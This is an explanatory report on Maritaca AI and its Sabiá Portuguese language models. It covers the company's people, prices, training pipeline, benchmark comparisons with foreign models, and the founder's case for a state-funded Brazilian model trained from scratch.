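# Maritaca AI and the Sabiá language models

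## The company, its people, its money and its products

Maritaca AI is a Brazilian company that builds large language models for Portuguese. Rodrigo Nogueira, a computer scientist, founded it in Campinas, a university city in São Paulo state, in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company's models are called Sabiá, and both names come from Brazilian birds. A maritaca is a small parrot and a sabiá is a thrush.

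A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token, which is usually a word or part of one. With further training it can answer questions, draft documents and operate other software. What the model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers let the public download the weights, and their models are called open-weights models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and charge customers for each token the model reads or writes, which is how Maritaca now makes most of its money. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference.

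Maritaca has so far adapted models that other organisations trained, and Nogueira wants the Brazilian state to fund something more ambitious. Much of the public information about the company comes from him or his staff.

### The founder and the researchers

Nogueira calls himself "CEO and founder" of Maritaca AI in *Why Brazil needs to train its own AIs from scratch*, an essay on the company's site from about May 2026. *Brazilian researchers develop their own chatGPT*, a Peq42 blog post about the company's early days, lists him as founder and chief executive, and Ramon Pires, Hugo Abonizio, Thales Almeida and Thiago Laitz as researchers. *Rodrigo Frassetto Nogueira*, an entry in the database of FAPESP, São Paulo state's research foundation, gives him the same title, but FAPESP took the text from his own academic CV. None of the three mentions a co-founder, so he appears to have founded the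 company alone.

Nogueira studied electrical engineering at the University of Campinas (Unicamp), one of Brazil's main public research universities, and spent the next four years at Siemens writing software for industrial control systems and electricity grids. He returned to Unicamp for a master's degree under Roberto Lotufo, and the two developed an algorithm for telling real fingerprints from fake ones. From 2014 to 2019 he did his doctorate at New York University under Kyunghyun Cho, a specialist in neural networks for language. Nogueira also lists an internship at Microsoft Research, a year and a half as a student researcher at Google, and a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

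Nogueira became known for his work on search. He was among the first to rank search results with BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. A conventional search engine first fetches candidate passages by matching their words against the query. BERT then processes the query and each passage together and scores how well the passage answers the query. A good passage can therefore rank highly even if it shares few words with the query. Nogueira also helped make BERTimbau, a version of BERT trained on Brazilian Portuguese and free to download. He says, citing Google Scholar, that he is one of the most cited computer scientists in Brazil.

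Nogueira was a senior research scientist at NeuralMind, a language-AI company that came out of Unicamp's laboratories, from April 2020 to September 2022. He started Maritaca the following month. Maritaca has looser ties to Unicamp, mainly through its people. Nogueira teaches there; he describes himself as an adjunct professor, while FAPESP describes him as a volunteer professor. He and Maritaca's researchers also still publish with Lotufo. He does not describe the company as a university spin-off.

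The papers give a better idea of who does what than the company's website does. Pires was first author of the 2023 paper that introduced Sabiá, written with Abonizio, Almeida and Nogueira. *Sabiá-2* (Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues, 2024) presented the second generation and listed the same four people as equal contributors. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) described the fourth and had seven authors from Maritaca, including Roseval Malaquias Junior and Giovana Kerche Bonás. Their other publications suggest some division of labour. Almeida has worked on collecting and filtering Portuguese text for training, Abonizio on ways of adding new facts to a finished model, and Malaquias on Juru, an earlier model for Brazilian law. Laitz, Almeida and Bonás helped build a test in which a model has to buy football tickets.

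Maritaca has not published a headcount. The closest figure is a list of seven authors, which leaves out anyone in sales or operations. Nogueira says that AI systems now write all of the company's code, so it may have few programmers.

### Money, customers and Jusbrasil

Maritaca has disclosed no funding round. *AI with Brazilian identity*, the company's page about itself, lists no investors, customers or revenue. The business site NeoFeed counted Maritaca among the pioneers in a survey of Brazilian companies that build their own models. It reported how much several others had raised but gave no figure for Maritaca.

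Funding at other companies gives some sense of scale. NeuralMind, Nogueira's former employer, has raised R$20 million (roughly US$4 million), part of it from Finep, the federal innovation agency. NeoSpace raised US$18 million in 2025 in a round led by the bank Itaú, which valued the company at US$100 million. In August 2026, Startupi's *Neospace negocia rodada de até US$ 250 milhões* (2026) reported that NeoSpace was negotiating another round of up to US$250 million. NeoSpace is an imperfect comparison for Maritaca because it sells banks, insurers and telecom operators a system that they train on their own records, and its founders had already sold a company to Itaú. NeoFeed found that most of NeoSpace's local rivals still have limited access to investment.

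Nogueira is listed as principal investigator on one public grant, which went to NeuralMind rather than Maritaca. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Innovative applications* (2024) lists R$1,048,816 from FAPESP's small-business programme for a search system.

It is unclear how Maritaca pays for training, which is expensive even for a company that starts from someone else's model. Nogueira estimates that adapting an open-weights model to a competitive standard costs from about US$1.5 million to more than US$20 million, but he presents these figures as general orders of magnitude, not as Maritaca's accounts. Laitz and colleagues trained Sabiá-4 on Google Cloud's TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks, but do not state the cost or mention any credits from Google. Nogueira proposes a public programme that would spend R$266 million on several laboratories. He counts Maritaca among the candidates,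 so he has a commercial interest in the proposal.

Some of the ways Maritaca's models reach users are public. Adapta One, a Brazilian workspace that brings together many companies' models, has offered Sabiá-3 alongside OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Adapta's help page *Sabiá-3*. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's cloud store, carries a small Portuguese-language model from Maritaca. The company also sells an enterprise plan with a contract and a service guarantee, and Maritaca AI's *Contributing to AI research* invites students, professors and researchers to apply for free credits.

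Two of the Sabiá-4 report's nine authors, Marcos Piau and Celio Larcher, work at Jusbrasil. Foley & Lardner, the law firm that represented MinutaIA when Jusbrasil bought it, describes Jusbrasil as Latin America's largest legal technology platform. MinutaIA sells AI drafting and research tools to more than 1,000 law firms and about 180 public institutions, including the São Paulo Court of Justice, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Brazilian Legaltech MinutaIA in Acquisition by Jusbrasil*.

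Jusbrasil is therefore at least a research partner, and a natural one for a model trained heavily on Brazilian law. It would also be an obvious customer, or a supplier of legal text, but Laitz and colleagues do not say that it is either. Neither company has announced that Jusbrasil holds a stake in Maritaca.

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The first model, Sabiá-65B, came out in 2023 and has 65 billion weights. The company described it as the first LLM specialised in Portuguese, and Maritaca AI's *A New Generation of Portuguese Large Language Models* (2024) dates its launch to "almost a year" before March 2024. A smaller model with 7 billion weights, Sabiá-7B, is still available for download. Maritaca built it from the weights of Meta's LLaMA. According to Maritaca AI's *Sabiá-7B*, it has the same licence as LLaMA, which permits only research, so businesses cannot build products on it.

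Maritaca AI released Sabiá-2 on 13 March 2024 and Sabiá-3 later that year. According to the dates in its *Blog da Maritaca*, the fourth generation began with Sabiazinho-4 ("little Sabiá"), a fast and cheap model, on 5 January 2026, followed by the larger Sabiá-4 on 19 January. The company released Sabiá-4 as a preview, and Maritaca AI's *Sabiá-4* promoted the model's handling of legal work, long documents and multi-step tasks with software tools. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, followed around the middle of the year. Its launch post, Maritaca AI's *Sabiá 4 Thinking*, is undated but converts foreign prices at the exchange rate of 19 June.

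The newest model is S5, which Maritaca lists on its price page as "New" without a launch date. It probably appeared in the second half of 2026, because the company didn't include it in an announcement that already covered Sabiá 4 Thinking.

The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, has grown a great deal over these releases. Maritaca AI estimates that a million tokens is about 700 pages of Portuguese. By that measure, Sabiá-7B, with 2,048 tokens, could hold about a page and a half, Sabiá-3 about 22 pages and Sabiá-4 about 90. Sabiá 4 Thinking and S5 take a million tokens, enough for a long court file in one piece.

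### Prices

Maritaca charges separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model generates (output). The standard prices below, in reais per million tokens, come from Maritaca AI's *Intelligence that speaks your language*. The last two columns add the company's 30% surcharge for inference in Brazil.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Input | Output | Input, Brazil only | Output, Brazil only |
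|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 1 million | R$0.50 | R$2.50 | R$0.65 | R$3.25 |
| Sabiazinho 4 | 128,000 | R$1.00 | R$4.00 | R$1.30 | R$5.20 |
| Sabiá 4 | 128,000 | R$5.00 | R$20.00 | R$6.50 | R$26.00 |
| Sabiá 4 Thinking | 1 million | R$5.00 | R$40.00 | R$6.50 | R$52.00 |

S5 costs a tenth as much as Sabiá 4 for input text and an eighth as much for output. It is cheaper even than Sabiazinho 4, which Maritaca designed as the cheap option, and the company does not explain the drop on its price page. Summarizing a lawyer's 700-page file in ten pages would cost about 54 centavos with S5 and about R$5.60 with Sabiá 4 Thinking. Both figures exclude the reasoning steps, which add to the output. The number of steps varies by model and task, so Maritaca prefers to compare the cost of running a whole set of tasks.

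Customers can adjust how much reasoning S5 does. The model can also search the web, run code and use a tool that Maritaca calls Data Ocean. Developers who already use OpenAI's models can switch to S5 by changing the address, the access key and the model name, because Maritaca's service accepts requests in the same format.

### Inference only in Brazil

For a 30% surcharge, customers can have a model run only on machines in the São Paulo region, so that nothing in the request leaves Brazil. Maritaca used to offer this only to customers with a specific contract, but opened it to everyone with *Inference 100% in Brazil*. Developers add "-br-sp" to the model's name, and the weights, abilities and context window stay the same.

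The company targets customers who cannot send data abroad because of a law, a public-sector rule or a contract. The uses it suggests include summarising a medical record, extracting the parties and the disputed amount from a legal complaint, sorting official letters by department, and flagging unusual transactions in a bank statement.

It cites the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, which gives extra protection to sensitive personal data such as health records. The law allows companies to transfer such data abroad on certain conditions, for instance when the parties sign standard contractual clauses that the data protection authority has approved. A hospital that runs inference on the São Paulo machines doesn't have to meet those conditions for that step, though it still needs a lawful basis for processing the records. Public bodies and banks may face stricter rules, under which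 the location of the machines can determine whether they may use a model.

Maritaca guarantees where the processing happens but does not say who operates the machines in São Paulo, so a customer who also needs a Brazilian operator would have to ask.

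## How the Sabiá models are built and how well they perform

Maritaca's method goes back to an experiment reported in *Sabiá* (Pires, Abonizio and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took Meta's LLaMA, which had been trained mostly on English, and continued training it on Portuguese web pages. Continued pre-training, which means training a finished model further on a large body of new text, costs far less than training a new model from random weights.

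Meta had trained the smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The Maritaca team trained it on another 10.4 billion, or about 1% as many. At list prices, the computing would have cost about US$9,000 for this model and US$80,000 for the version with 65 billion weights, but Google Cloud granted the team time on its TPU chips.

### The 2023 results

The team tested the models on Poeta, a set of 14 Portuguese datasets that includes university entrance exams, tweets and film reviews. Raw scores on such different tests are hard to average, because guessing earns 50% on a yes/no test and only 20% on a test with five options. Pires and colleagues therefore used the normalized preferred metric (NPM), which is the average over all datasets of:

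100 × (model's score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. A model that gets 60% right scores 20 on a yes/no test and 50 on a test with five options per question.

| Model | Datasets written in Portuguese | Datasets translated from English | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.2 | 45.8 | 33.0 |
| Sabiá-7B | 43.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.1 | 68.4 | 63.7 |
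| Sabiá-65B | 69.2 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

The smaller model gained 23 points on the datasets written in Portuguese and 8 on the translated ones. Pires and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from knowledge about Brazil, and less from better Portuguese. The translated tests include questions that English text already covers, such as whether a PO box comes before the street address. The gains were among the largest on the entrance exams, which require knowledge of Brazilian history, geography and literature.

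Some of the test questions could have been in the training text. The team could rule this out for one exam, the 2022 national high school exam (ENEM), because it came out nine months after they stopped collecting text. The models improved more on it than they did on average.

Sabiá-7B's score on six English tasks fell from 50.1 to 49.0, which Pires and colleagues treated as a trade-off of specialisation. The evidence for this is weak, because they used at most 350 questions per task and Sabiá-7B beat LLaMA on two of the six.

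Meta soon released a better base model, LLaMA-2-7B, which Maritaca AI lists at 43.7 on the same Portuguese tests. This removed about two thirds of Sabiá-7B's advantage. A company that adapts other developers' models has to repeat the work whenever a better base model appears.

### How Maritaca develops a model

Maritaca now starts each generation with a list of tasks that the next model should do better, such as writing a legal motion or summarising a medical record. Nogueira, in *Scaling LLM training at Maritaca AI*, says that ideas for the list come from customers' complaints, rivals' new features and tasks that no model yet does well. For each task, the staff build a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, before they change the model. They run the current Sabiá and competing models of similar size or price on it. Without the benchmark, they could not tell whether a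 fix that worked on three examples had made the model worse elsewhere.

Many of the older benchmarks are multiple-choice. A model can pick the right option about Brazil's economy and still write a bad essay on it, so Maritaca increasingly uses rubric grading, in which a second language model, the judge, checks a long answer against a list of criteria. For a legal motion, the criteria might be whether the motion cites the right article, has the formal structure of an initial petition and supports the request with case law. The score is the share of criteria the answer meets. Maritaca can also give the judge a tool for looking up legislation, so that it catches invented citations.

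Continued pre-training comes next, usually on tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Maritaca collects much of this text by focused crawling. A small classifier picks the relevant pages from a starting set, a crawler follows the links on those pages, and the classifier filters the new pages in the same way. The crawler does not follow links from pages the classifier rejects. Maritaca keeps some low-quality documents because a badly written page may contain a fact that appears nowhere else.

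Maritaca also rewrites documents before training on them. A language model predicts text from left to right. If a document gives the answer to a problem as 40 metres and explains the calculation afterwards, the model has to predict "40" without the reasoning, and can learn little more than to guess. Maritaca uses a fairly small language model to put the problem first, the reasoning next and the answer last. Rewriting hundreds of billions of tokens takes a sizable part of the computing budget, though the company can reuse the text in many training runs. Nogueira says it is still unclear whether a stronger rewriting model would help much.

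In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on a much smaller set of good answers. Maritaca pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write or revise some of them. To produce others, it has several strong models answer the same question and keeps the parts they agree on. Nogueira does not name those models.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several answers to each request, each answer gets a score, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If all the answers are about equally good, the weights barely change. RL therefore mostly strengthens what the model can already do some of the time, and the earlier stages have to supply the basic ability.

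Programming tasks are easy to score because a developer can run the code against tests. No program can establish that a legal motion is well argued or that a medical analysis is complete, so Maritaca also uses the judge model and its rubric for most of its RL. A weakness of this method is that training also rewards answers the judge mistakenly scores highly.

Nogueira admits that after so many rounds of tuning against the same benchmarks, some of the measured gains may come from fitting those particular questions and may not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. To address this, Maritaca keeps writing new benchmarks.

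### Base models and chips from abroad

Laitz and colleagues describe training Sabiá-4 in four stages. They continued pre-training on general Portuguese and Brazilian legal text, extended the context window to 128,000 tokens with naturally long documents, and then used SFT to train the model on conversation, code, law and the use of software tools. The last stage, which they call preference alignment, was meant to improve writing style and attention to detail in requests, but they do not specify the algorithm.

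They consider the legal text essential to the model's later performance on legal tasks, but report no comparison with a model trained without it. They also do not say how much text they used or which model they started from, beyond calling it "a general-purpose base model". *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), a clinical evaluation that includes Sabiá-4, lists Sabiá-4's number of weights as undisclosed. Nogueira discusses the sizes of two Chinese open-weights families, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4, when he explains how Maritaca scales up its training, but he does not say that any Sabiá model is based on either.

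Maritaca depends on foreign suppliers for hardware too. It does pre-training and SFT on Google's TPUs. Nogueira says they are harder to program than Nvidia's GPUs and give less computing per dollar, but Google rents them by the second, so engineers can try an idea on a large cluster and shut the cluster down if the idea fails. Maritaca halves the price by running pre-training on machines that Google can take back at any moment. It saves the model's state every 30 to 60 minutes so that it loses little work when interrupted.

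Reinforcement learning runs mainly on GPUs, which are better at generating large numbers of answers. Maritaca rents the GPUs on long contracts and also serves customers with them. It uses them for development at night and at weekends, and returns them to customer use when traffic rises.

### What a generation might cost

Nogueira works through the cost of one large training run. His example is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that Maritaca also uses, in which only a small part of the network is active for each token. It has 1.6 trillion weights in total and 49 billion active ones, and it trains on 500 billion tokens. A standard rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per active weight per token:

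6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.47 × 10²³ operations

An Nvidia B200 chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses around 40% of that capacity. At that rate, the run takes about 45,000 GPU-hours. It would cost US$0.2 million at a specialist provider's price of US$4.40 an hour, or US$0.55 million at a big cloud company's price of US$12. All 1.6 trillion weights have to be in memory even though few are active at once, so the job needs about 150 chips, which would finish it in about 13 days.

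Most of the money goes on experiments before that run. Nogueira's budget for a whole generation is about US$1.4 million at the cheaper rate:

| Work | Number of runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training small models (3 to 30 billion weights) | 500 | US$0.66 million |
| Testing the small models | 500 | US$0.11 million |
| Medium models (30 to 300 billion), with testing | 10 | US$0.36 million |
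| Largest model (about 1 trillion), with testing | 1 or 2 | US$0.30 million |

The team uses the small runs to try out new data, rewrites and scoring methods. Settings that work on a small model often fail on a large one, so the medium runs are necessary.

These figures are an illustration, not the disclosed specification of any Sabiá model. Nogueira chose a size close to that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and priced the work on Nvidia chips, whereas Maritaca pre-trains on Google's. The budget covers only computing, not salaries or the experts' fees. It is just below the minimum he gives elsewhere for a competitive adapted model, about US$1.5 million.

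### Results up to Sabiá-4

After Sabiá-2, Maritaca's researchers identified mathematics and coding as the main abilities to improve. *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reported that Sabiá-3 matched the average performance of the leading models of its time at a quarter to a third of the cost per token.

*Exploring Brazil's LLM Fauna* offers some outside support for the Sabiá-3 result. It compares six Brazilian models with OpenAI's GPT-4o on summarising text, simplifying it and answering questions in Portuguese, using automatic measures, a judge model and human graders. GPT-4o came first, and the Sabiá-3 family was close behind.

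For Sabiá-4, Laitz and colleagues ran a wider set of tests, and Maritaca AI published the cost of running each model on them. The table compares Sabiá-4 with a cheap Chinese open-weights model and two expensive American models at their high reasoning settings.

| Test | Sabiá-4 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian federal laws (%) | 97.4 | 65.9 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
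| Drafting as a lawyer (0–10) | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.73 | 8.90 |
| Drafting as a judge (0–10) | 5.08 | 4.52 | 6.99 | 7.48 |
| Using software tools (%) | 72.2 | 67.8 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| 13 Brazilian exams (%) | 86.6 | 82.0 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Following instructions (%) | 82.0 | 84.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| Conversation (% of wins over GPT-4o) | 53.8 | 65.6 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Cost of all tests | R$80 | R$44 | R$752 | R$804 |

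Sabiá-4's only clear win is on the federal laws test, in which the model reads a passage and picks the law it comes from, or reads the name of a law and picks the matching passage. The test favors models that have learned a lot of Brazilian legislation, so the result fits the 2023 finding that continued pre-training adds local knowledge.

Two other tests measure legal drafting. The lawyer's test uses 105 questions from the written stage of the bar exam, with the official marking guidelines, and the judge's test uses recent exams for people applying to become judges. Sabiá-4 beat Qwen on both but lost to the two American models by more than a point, even though it had done better than them on legal knowledge.

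Sabiá-4 improved most over Sabiá-3.1 in using software tools, where its score rose from 43.1% to 72.2%. Two of the four tool-use tests, buying football tickets and making bank payments, are scored by the estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time scores about 51%.

Oddly, Sabiazinho-4, the small and cheap model, won 66.0% of its conversation comparisons with GPT-4o, while the larger Sabiá-4 won 53.8%. Laitz and colleagues do not explain why, and the test has only 150 conversations. Qwen3-235B won 65.6% and cost R$0.90 to run, compared with R$2.38 for Sabiá-4. By Maritaca's own measurements, Qwen looks both better and cheaper than Sabiá-4 for ordinary chat, though the case for Sabiá-4 is stronger in legal work.

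### Sabiá 4 Thinking and S5

Maritaca AI compared its reasoning model on eleven benchmarks with three leading models of mid-2026, which used medium reasoning settings. In the table, "internal" means Maritaca has not published the test.

| Benchmark | Status | Sabiá 4 Thinking | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix-Bench (bank payments) | Internal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
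| Ticket-Bench (buying tickets) | Public | 98 | 100 | 98 | 96.7 |
| MARCA (web research) | Public | 83.9 | 84.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| Grading bar exam answers | Internal | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 90.1 |
| Legal drafting | Internal | 77.7 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Extracting facts from court cases | Internal | 92.3 | 91.4 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| BLUEX (university entrance exams) | Public | 93 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
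| ENAMED (medical exam) | Public | 94.4 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| POSCOMP (computing exam) | Public | 90.8 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 96.2 |
| PoETa v2 (44 language tasks) | Public | 83.7 | 85 | 83.3 | 86.3 |
| Sotaques Digitais (everyday Portuguese) | Public | 94.6 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| **Average** | | **90.8** | **92.4** | **92.8** | **92.5** |
| **Cost of all tests** | | **R$206** | **R$281** | **R$449** | **R$590** |

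Sabiá 4 Thinking scored within about two points of the others and was the cheapest to run, costing 27% less than Gemini and 65% less than Opus. Those costs include each model's reasoning steps.

Sabiá 4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 tied at an average of 86.7% on three legal tests in Maritaca's own results table, although the company says its model leads in law. GPT-5.4 scored higher on two of the tests, and Sabiá scored almost five points higher on the third, which tested drafting. GPT-5.4 also graded the drafting test, so any bias towards its own style would have worked against Sabiá. That makes Sabiá's lead in drafting more believable, but nobody outside Maritaca can check it because all three tests are internal.

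Sabiá's overall standing also depends on whether the tests are internal or public. It averages 90.0% on the four internal tests, level with GPT-5.4 and slightly ahead of the other two models. On the seven public tests it averages 91.2%, while its rivals average 94.0% to 94.5%. Maritaca may have tuned the model to its own tests, as Nogueira warns can happen, or it may have written tests for the work its customers need.

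Some of the public benchmarks are not independent of Maritaca AI. The company lists BLUEX and MARCA among its own publications, and *PoETa v2* (Almeida, Pires and colleagues, 2025) comes from researchers at Unicamp and Maritaca. About three quarters of the tasks in PoETa v2 are translated from English, and the 2023 experiment found that Portuguese training helped less on translated tasks.

Researchers outside Maritaca built the medical test from the 2025 national exam for medical graduates and tried 22 models on it (Correia, Castro and colleagues, 2026, *Class of LLMs*). Large general models beat models of similar size specialised in medicine, which is some evidence against specialisation, at least in that field. The exam has 90 questions, so Sabiá 4 Thinking's deficit is three or four answers.

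Sabiá 4 Thinking came last on Sotaques Digitais, about three points behind, an awkward result for a company that specialises in Portuguese. The benchmark has 90 scenarios with irony, idioms and regional expressions of the kind people use on WhatsApp, and Maritaca calls it the benchmark closest to how Brazilians write.

Maritaca says the new model's biggest improvement over Sabiá 4 is in using tools, but the table has no scores for Sabiá 4. The earlier figure of 72.2% is not comparable, because the company now requires one success on the ticket and payment tests instead of three.

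The rival models in the table are already out of date. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Souza (2026) in *‘GPT 5.6 Sol’*. That was a week after the date of the exchange rate Maritaca used for its costs. Anthropic followed with Opus 5 on 24 July, according to Carneiro (2026) in *Claude Opus 5 é lançado com desempenho próximo ao polêmico Fable 5*, and with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Costa (2026) in *Anthropic lança dois novos modelos de IA*.

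Maritaca does not appear to have published test results for S5, so a customer choosing between it and the much more expensive Sabiá 4 Thinking would have to test both.

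## The case for a Brazilian model trained from scratch

Nogueira wants public money so that Maritaca and other Brazilian teams can learn to train a language model from random weights instead of adapting foreign ones. The federal government's AI plan for 2024 to 2028, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), already includes a national language model.

### What the government has planned and bought

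In July 2024 the government presented a draft of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), with projected spending of R$23.03 billion, more than half of it as credit. Action 9 of the plan was a large language model in Portuguese, with a budget of R$1.1 billion and a target of a robust model within 12 months, according to the slides, Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024).

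Nogueira compares his proposal with the R$1 billion that he says the PBIA originally offered for training a national model. The actual amount was R$1.1 billion, but it also had to pay for collecting and cleaning Brazilian datasets, and part of it was to come from loans and private companies.

The science ministry's final text, *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (MCTI, 2025), keeps Action 9 but gives it no budget or deadline. A ministry table on gov.br from April 2025 still listed R$1.1 billion for it. It is unclear how much of that the government has spent. In May 2026 Nogueira still described Brazil's first generation of models trained from scratch as something to come.

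Maritaca has a small place in the plan. The 2024 slides list MariTalk among examples of companies' AI tools and describe it as a Portuguese and Spanish chatbot for Latin America. The entry comes with no funding, and the same list includes four projects involving OpenAI. Maritaca may benefit more from a programme in the final plan to support national companies that supply foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products.

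The large sums announced so far are for computers. In August 2026 the government announced a package of R$2.2 billion, according to Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*, or R$2.5 billion, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). About R$1 billion is for a supercomputer in Rio Grande do Norte, which companies, universities and public bodies will share from late 2027. Another R$1.3 billion over five years is for a computing centre in Rio de Janeiro with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. The government wants to use that centre mainly to develop language models, CDO Magazine reports.

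The supercomputer's planned speed is 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That equals about 3,200 of Nvidia's B200 chips, if the government and Nogueira count operations in the same number format. It is a lot of computing for a country that, according to its science ministry, lacks the infrastructure to develop large models. But Brazil also needs people who know how to train such models, and Nogueira wants to fill that gap.

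### Nogueira's argument

Nogueira's argument starts from how fast AI is improving and who controls it. When he wrote, Anthropic had given only a handful of companies access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos. Brazilian institutions were already building on foreign models. The São Paulo Court of Justice uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft to draft case summaries, and the federal audit court's assistant, ChatTCU, runs on foreign models too. Nogueira fears that a foreign government could threaten to cut off access to these models during a political dispute. In his view, a Brazilian alternative would improve the country's bargaining position even if it were much weaker than the best models.

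The obvious reply is that Brazil could download an open-weights model and run it at home. Nogueira has three answers. Open-weights models are worse than the best commercial ones, fewer companies are publishing their best weights, and adapting a model well takes expertise that few teams have. His estimates of the cost explain why most companies choose to adapt:

| Stage | From scratch: tokens | From scratch: cost | Adapting: tokens | Adapting: cost |
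|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10–30 trillion | US$100 million to over 1 billion | 100 billion–1 trillion | US$1–10 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10–100 billion | US$1–10 million | 1–10 billion | US$50,000–500,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 billion–1 trillion | US$10 million to over 100 million | 10–100 billion | US$500,000 to over 10 million |

A Brazilian investor who wants a quick return has little reason to pay for training a model from scratch, because adapting an open-weights model or putting an interface on top of a foreign company's service costs less. Nogueira concludes that private companies won't learn to train models from scratch unless the state pays for the first attempts.

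The weak point in the argument is the claim that foreign control makes training from scratch necessary. If a foreign supplier cut Brazil off, a model already running on machines in Brazil would keep working, whoever had trained it. An open-weights model is therefore a fallback of the kind Nogueira wants. Whether Brazil needs more depends mostly on how good the open models are and whether new ones keep appearing.

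### The dispute over open weights

Nogueira's evidence on quality comes partly from Maritaca's own tests of Sabiá-4, in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro beat the best open-weights models. He also cites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). DeepSeek's published scores put its V4 model level with Claude Opus 4.6, but V4 was clearly behind on tests that CAISI had kept private, which is a good reason to distrust developers' own numbers. Nogueira's claim about the trend is shakier, because he writes in the body of the essay that CAISI found a widening gap, but in his caption to its chart that the gap "has held".

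He also cites OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In January 2026, four companies with closed models had 66% of its traffic. OpenRouter's users are mostly Western developers, so this share reflects what they prefer to buy and is little evidence of whether an open model would be good enough for a Brazilian court.

Later evidence on the quality of open-weight models is less favourable to Nogueira. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In May, Nogueira had put Kimi among the models that "fall well short". His warning that benchmark gains may not carry over to new tasks still applies, but a lag of three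 months is short for most public services.

Companies are also still releasing open-weights models. Nogueira named Mistral as one of the companies that no longer published their best models openly, but in late October the French company released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Raschka's comparison also includes Amazon's Ergo, a new American open-weights model about six months behind the best closed ones.

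US export policy provides the best support for Nogueira's worry. Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Nogueira had expected money to be the problem, because he doubted that the hedge fund behind DeepSeek would fund open research indefinitely. If Chinese laboratories slow down or stop publishing, Brazil would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated.

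So the dependence is real but less urgent than he suggests. That is a better reason to build skill over several years than to rush out a product, and his proposal is closer to the first.

### How the programme would work

Nogueira proposes three phases of six months each. At the end of a phase the weaker teams leave and the survivors get more money.

| Phase | Teams | Money per team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
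| 1 | 20 | R$4 million | R$80 million |
| 2 | 8 | R$12 million | R$96 million |
| 3 | 3 | R$30 million | R$90 million |
| Whole programme | | R$46 million for a finalist | R$266 million |

He takes the design from South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, which has a budget of about US$160 million. The Korean science ministry chose five consortia from 15 applications in August 2025 and cut them to three in January 2026, with more evaluations every six months. Korea has three times as much money for a quarter as many starting teams, and its contestants include LG and SK Telecom, which are far larger than Maritaca.

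A team would be eligible for the Brazilian programme if it had a formal link to a Brazilian institution, or if at least half its members were Brazilian or had lived in the country for two years. Three leading LLMs would then score the applicants, mainly on deep-learning papers per member, citations per member, GitHub stars (a rough measure of a program's popularity) and downloads of published models and datasets. Only work finished by May 2026 would count, to prevent applicants from flooding the system with new material. Rejected teams could appeal to a human committee.

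Each Phase 1 team would also write a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. A benchmark would qualify only if the scores of DeepSeek V4 and Llama-2-7B, an old model, differed by at least 30 points, which excludes tests that are far too easy or far too hard. All 20 models would take the teams' 20 benchmarks plus ten public ones, and the eight with the highest total scores would advance. Those eight teams would write new tests for the next cut.

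This makes it hard for a team to win by preparing for one known exam. But adding up raw scores gives more weight to tests with widely spread results, and each team would know its own questions in advance. A team could also score higher by starting from a strong foreign model than by training a small one from scratch, and the auditors would have to prevent this because the scoring does not.

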